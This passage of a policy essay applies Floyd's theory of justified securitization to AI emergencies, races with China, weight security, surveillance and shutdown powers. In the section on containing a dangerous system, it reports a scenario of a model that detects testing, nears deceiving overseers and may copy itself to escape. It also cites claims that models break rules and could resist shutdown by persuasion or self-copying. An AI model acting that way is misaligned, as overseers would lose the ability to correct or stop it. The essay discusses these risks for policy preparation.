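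| Starting | Chance of success | Emergency action is likelier to work than less harmful options |
| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and address only this danger |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures work, aim to do the least harm, and hurt the thing protected less than giving up would |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Officials respect a limited number of relevant human rights |
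| Ending | Timing | Measures end once the danger has gone, or at once if they were never justified |
| Ending | Action | The government stops the measures and the alarming language, ideally in public |
| Ending | Long-term aim | It repairs damage so that the emergency does not return |

An emergency without a just reason cannot meet any of the other conditions for starting one. When officials weigh the benefits of an emergency against its harms, they may count only the benefit of removing the danger they named. For example, if a president declares an emergency over Chinese AI, the jobs that new data centres bring cannot help to justify it.

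Floyd requires neither a legitimate authority nor a public vote. She wants the theory to cover groups other than governments, and she thinks the conditions about referent and intention already exclude people who would use an emergency for their own benefit. Those two conditions may not be enough in the case of AI, where many of the people raising the alarm are sincere and also stand to profit.

### When an emergency becomes a duty

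Floyd argues that a government may take emergency measures if it has good grounds to expect them to work better than ordinary policy. Just war theorists usually say that a state may fight only as a last resort, but Floyd doesn't apply this condition to emergency measures. She reasons that people defending themselves may choose the option that looks best on the evidence, without first trying options that look worse.

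In Floyd's *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, last resort instead determines when a government must act. The duty normally arises once the government has tried the feasible, less harmful options at least once and they have failed. Before then, it can only predict that they would fail, and Floyd thinks such a prediction is too uncertain to take away the government's freedom to choose a response. She also gives practical reasons for trying ordinary measures first. A government might face ten threats that emergency action would handle best but have the resources for only five. Ordinary measures would reduce some of the threats and show which ones still needed emergency action.

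Floyd's earlier paper, *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize* (2019), compares three meanings of last resort. If a government had to exhaust every alternative, it could never act, because it could always try one more round of talks. If it only had to judge emergency action the best option, "last resort" would be the wrong name. Floyd chose the middle version, in which a government must try the alternatives once, although she accepts that the delay can do harm. Her later work makes an exception when the evidence is already clear, so a government facing incoming missiles, for example, need not try diplomacy before shooting them down.

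The United States has mostly relied on voluntary promises from AI companies, so it can hardly say that ordinary regulation has failed. On Floyd's account, it therefore has no general duty to declare an AI emergency. But it might still be allowed to declare one based on a forecast, and forecasts about AI are among the least reliable that governments use. There is a good case for a stricter rule than Floyd's that requires officials to try ordinary measures first unless the delay would be dangerous.

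### Objections to the theory

Some scholars reject Floyd's starting point. In a review of Floyd's *The Morality of Security*, McDonald (2020) notes that others developed securitisation theory to explain how people come to see something as a threat, so a condition about "objective" threats may seem out of place. Floyd replies that scholars can study how people talk about threats without denying that some are real, and that only a real threat could justify breaking normal rules. Her reply is convincing, but "sufficiently high probability" is vague, so people who accept the condition could still disagree about whether a 2% risk of losing to China is enough.

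In the symposium, the lawyer Fiona de Londras argued that Floyd's theory misses measures designed to be permanent. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing. Committees and reporting duties followed, and the council keeps renewing their mandates, so none of this looks like a temporary exception. Paul Roe, a security scholar, similarly objected that Floyd considers only one way of dealing with a threat. For example, the police can jail burglars, homeowners can fit alarms, and a city can open youth centres that give young people a better option than burglary, but only jail resembles the harsh measures in Floyd's theory.

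Floyd largely conceded both points. She had started with the most harmful measures because they need the most justification, and she thought milder, lasting measures might need a separate theory with more emphasis on public consent. Much AI policy, including export licences and investment rules, would fall under that second theory, which she has only sketched.

The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected to the condition about success because slave uprisings in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had almost no chance of success, yet people now admire them. Floyd answered that she compares emergency measures only with less harmful options, so even a desperate act can pass if no milder option is more likely to succeed. The condition is therefore weaker than it sounds. A drastic AI measure with a 2% chance of success would pass if every less harmful alternative had a 1% chance, and only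 the proportionality condition could then rule it out.

Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubted that frightened officials would work through a list of moral conditions. They might say they had no time, or deny that they were doing anything exceptional. Floyd pointed out that about two weeks passed in Britain between Boris Johnson's first advice to stay at home with coronavirus symptoms and the legal lockdown. She also thinks a shared moral vocabulary would help the public hold leaders to account, as the language of just war sometimes does. Loader would rather strengthen ordinary democratic politics so that it can deal with threats without emergency measures.

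### Why a race can defeat its own purpose

The chance of success is the hardest condition to judge for AI, because a measure meant to win a race also changes what the rival does. This is the security dilemma. Chinese officials can see new American data centres but can't see the motive for building them, so they build too, and American officials take this as proof that they were right to worry.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI is a bad case because a model that finds software flaws can help its owner fix or exploit them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side might believe it would win a war. Either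 government might also fear that the other's AI could soon locate its nuclear submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would keep the submarines hidden, but even a mistaken fear could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, also give reasons not to race. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A nuclear-armed rival would then have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if they kept control,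 the few people who commanded the system could overpower their own country's courts and voters.

A state could avoid the danger of attack if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing. The state could try to keep its project secret, but the data centres, electricity use and movement of researchers would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and neither side could spare time for safety.

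Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

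Other numbers, also invented for illustration, change the answer a great deal.

| Assumption | Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for holding back alone | Trust needed before holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 2 | 0 | 11% |
| A lone racer would probably stay safe | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| Being left behind would be a disaster | 2 | −20 | 72% |
| Winning is better than mutual restraint | 12 | 0 | No amount is enough |

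People who favour a race usually believe something like the last two rows. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that would build superintelligence despite the danger. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if an agreement cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the government would do better to hold back.

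A lot depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres visible to satellites. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make checking harder. Companies also use large data centres for ordinary commercial work, so inspectors might have to learn what was running inside them, which neither government would welcome.

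Their argument is still a problem for advocates of an emergency race. If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, coming second would be a setback a country could survive, so there would be no just reason for emergency measures. If it would, the race itself could cause a war or a loss of control. The advocates' best reply is that China will race whatever America does, but the public evidence for that is weak.

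### A lead, or a threat of sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks racing could make AI safer. In *Situational Awareness* he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to work on safety. A country could pause for six months to fix a dangerous system if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead. He also wanted the United States to use its lead to set up international safety rules.

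Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps in this plan. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States finished, and then accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. American leaders would have to want to use the lead for safety work, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. A monopoly could also help a dictator at home. The plan works only if the lead is large and the government willingly gives some of it up, and a hard race makes both less likely. The plan is also a poor argument for dropping safety tests, since the lead was supposed to provide time for safety work.

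Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They warned that a bid for a superintelligence monopoly would provoke rivals to sabotage it, first with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They thought this threat could stop every major power from trying. They feared that without restraint, officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

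Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a dangerous AI project may look like an ordinary commercial one until late in its development. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, although either might take that risk if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. Relying on deterrence for stability is also dangerous because cyberattacks on an AI project might fail, leaving the threatened country to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

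### Whether fewer rules mean a faster and safer country

Removing rules to win an AI race needs its own justification. Abiri says this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers substantially, and arriving first adds more security than it takes away. He rejects all three premises.

His strongest evidence concerns whether a lead would last. By one estimate he cites, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, yet Chinese models stay close behind. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell 280-fold in about two years, so followers can soon afford what only leaders could. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. None of this shows what would happen if AI began to improve itself much faster than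 any rival could copy it.

Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay comes mostly from other industries. The median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. Financial firms that completed testing in a British regulatory "sandbox" attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others, but those firms may have been better to begin with, and another study he cites found a rise in funding of only 15%. A ten-month review would also be very long for an AI model. China's rules held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months, which shows both that Chinese companies face delays too and that rules can cause them. If leads last only months, a review that long could use up a whole lead, and Abiri has to argue that such a short lead was never worth much.

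Abiri points out that cheap AI already helps propagandists and criminals, and that governments need laws to make companies label synthetic media or pay for foreseeable harm. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. But a foreign propagandist can download a model that adds no labels, so American rules would not stop him. The argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities. If an American company skips its tests and releases a model that can help make a biological weapon, America's enemies can use it too. Abiri gives good reason to doubt that removing safety rules makes a country safer, though he does not show that every existing rule is useful.

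### Compulsory security for frontier models

A law could require frontier developers to guard their model weights against theft, limit who can copy them and report break-ins. Most people would not find this shocking, since governments already demand security at nuclear plants and airports. Such a law doesn't need an emergency to justify it, so Floyd's conditions hardly apply.

A harsher version would put AI researchers under constant surveillance, move their work to isolated government sites and exclude people born in China. That would be an emergency measure, and whether it is justified depends on its chance of success, since it has to protect the weights better than the mild version. Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme security could drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in one place would give an enemy a single target. They add that rivals will keep up with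 the project if their spies can get in, and may consider attacking it if they can't. Tight security would also make deterrence by cyberattack harder, leaving only the more violent forms of sabotage.

Good security is still worth having, because a dangerous model would be hard to contain once stolen. To justify measures beyond ordinary law, officials would need evidence on whether a foreign state has stolen frontier weights, how much the theft helped compared with distillation, and how many researchers the harsh rules would drive away. If most of China's progress comes from its own research and from querying public products, even perfect laboratory security would do little to slow it.

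### Suspending rules to build faster

Whether suspending environmental rules is justified again depends on the chance of success. A suspension helps only if the rules are the main cause of delay. If a project is waiting for turbines, transformers or a grid connection, a shorter review does extra harm and saves no time. If reviews are the bottleneck, the government could hire more reviewers or set firm deadlines before suspending any rules. Officials would need to publish what is delaying each project and how many months a suspension would save. The Trump administration's obstruction of wind power during its declared energy emergency also raises a question about right intention.

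Suspending safety tests for AI models is harder to defend, because it can expose people to the kind of harm the emergency is meant to prevent. The deciding condition is necessity, which requires that a measure do less harm to what it protects than abandoning the emergency would. If the aim is to protect Americans from dangerous AI in Chinese hands, releasing an untested American system immediately adds a new danger in return for a small and uncertain reduction in the old one.

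A suspension of testing might be justified if a hostile state were weeks away from deploying a system that would overwhelm American defences, and only an untested American model could stop it. Officials would need to know how close the rival was, whether the new model would work as a defence, and what the skipped tests were likely to find. They could also keep the model away from the public and use it only for defence. A general promise to win the AI race falls far short of this standard.

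### Watching everyone to find a few agents

AI could read a whole population's messages, travel records and bank transfers and flag people who behave like foreign agents. Floyd's discrimination condition might not rule this out, since it protects only a limited number of rights. Her theory can be permissive, and McDonald notes that she even thinks torture is sometimes morally permissible. Whether this surveillance is justified depends on whether it meets the necessity condition.

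Suppose that 1,000 foreign agents live among 260 million adults, and that a very accurate system catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag 900 agents and about 260,000 innocent people, so roughly one suspect in 290 would be an agent. Investigating the rest would greatly harm people who had done nothing wrong.

Now suppose the government uses the same system only on the 5,000 people who can copy frontier model weights, ten of whom are agents. It would catch about nine agents and wrongly flag about five innocent people. Targeted monitoring is more useful to investigators and affects a tiny part of the population, all of whom could agree to it when they took the job. As long as that option exists, mass surveillance cannot be the least harmful way to protect the weights.

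A government with a wider aim, such as finding agents who spread propaganda or plan sabotage, could not rely on watching laboratory staff. It would have to estimate how many agents there were, show real error rates, and explain why trained agents would not change their behaviour. The record of bulk telephone collection gives little reason to expect success. Even a system that worked would be hard to shut down, because nobody could prove that the last agent had gone.

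### Containing a dangerous system

The case for emergency powers is much stronger when an AI system is itself the immediate danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. The model can recognise when it is being tested and is close to being able to deceive its overseers. The safety team fears that it will soon escape and copy itself to a distant data centre. The company keeps using it because a less cautious competitor might get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call.

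Parts of this scenario no longer look far-fetched. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, citing August 2026 reports on a hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. They also cite evidence that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested.

If an AI system were about to escape, a government might need to cut off a data centre within hours, without a hearing. The danger would be specific, cutting off the data centre would address it directly, and any delay could make the measure useless. This resembles Floyd's example of the incoming missile, so officials would not have to try ordinary measures first. They might even have a duty to act.

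An emergency shutdown would have to come early to succeed. Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself or talk people out of switching it off. Officials who must wait for proof that a system has escaped could therefore act too late, but if they can act on suspicion alone, a false alarm could cut off hospitals and businesses. It is not known how reliably anyone could detect such a system, or whether shutting down one site would stop it.

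Wasil and colleagues mostly recommend ordinary preparation: regular interviews with developers, government inspectors inside the companies, a hotline staffed by experts, drills, and warning signs agreed in advance. Legislators could authorise all of this without declaring an emergency, so only the shutdown would need emergency powers.

### When ordinary regulation is too slow

Ordinary risk regulation suits dangers that build gradually and mistakes that people can correct. A regulator can require tests before release, inspect security, collect accident reports and tighten the rules as evidence comes in. Companies know what they have to do and can appeal. If a rule is too strict, the harm is usually some delay.

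Ordinary regulation can also work quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded similar aircraft the next day. It didn't need a declared emergency, because Congress had long ago given it the necessary powers and inspectors. An AI regulator with similar powers could pause the use of a model while engineers investigated a fault.

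Passing a new law is the slow part of regulation, but regulators are also slow when they have no access to the companies. If a model gained a dangerous ability next month, Congress could not design a new agency in time. Ordinary regulation would also fail if the first accident were irreversible, because regulators normally learn from accidents. Both problems are reasons to create the regulator early. Even a well-prepared regulator might need emergency help if a developer defied its order, a dangerous system were spreading across several countries, or stopping the system meant cutting power to facilities outside the regulator's control.
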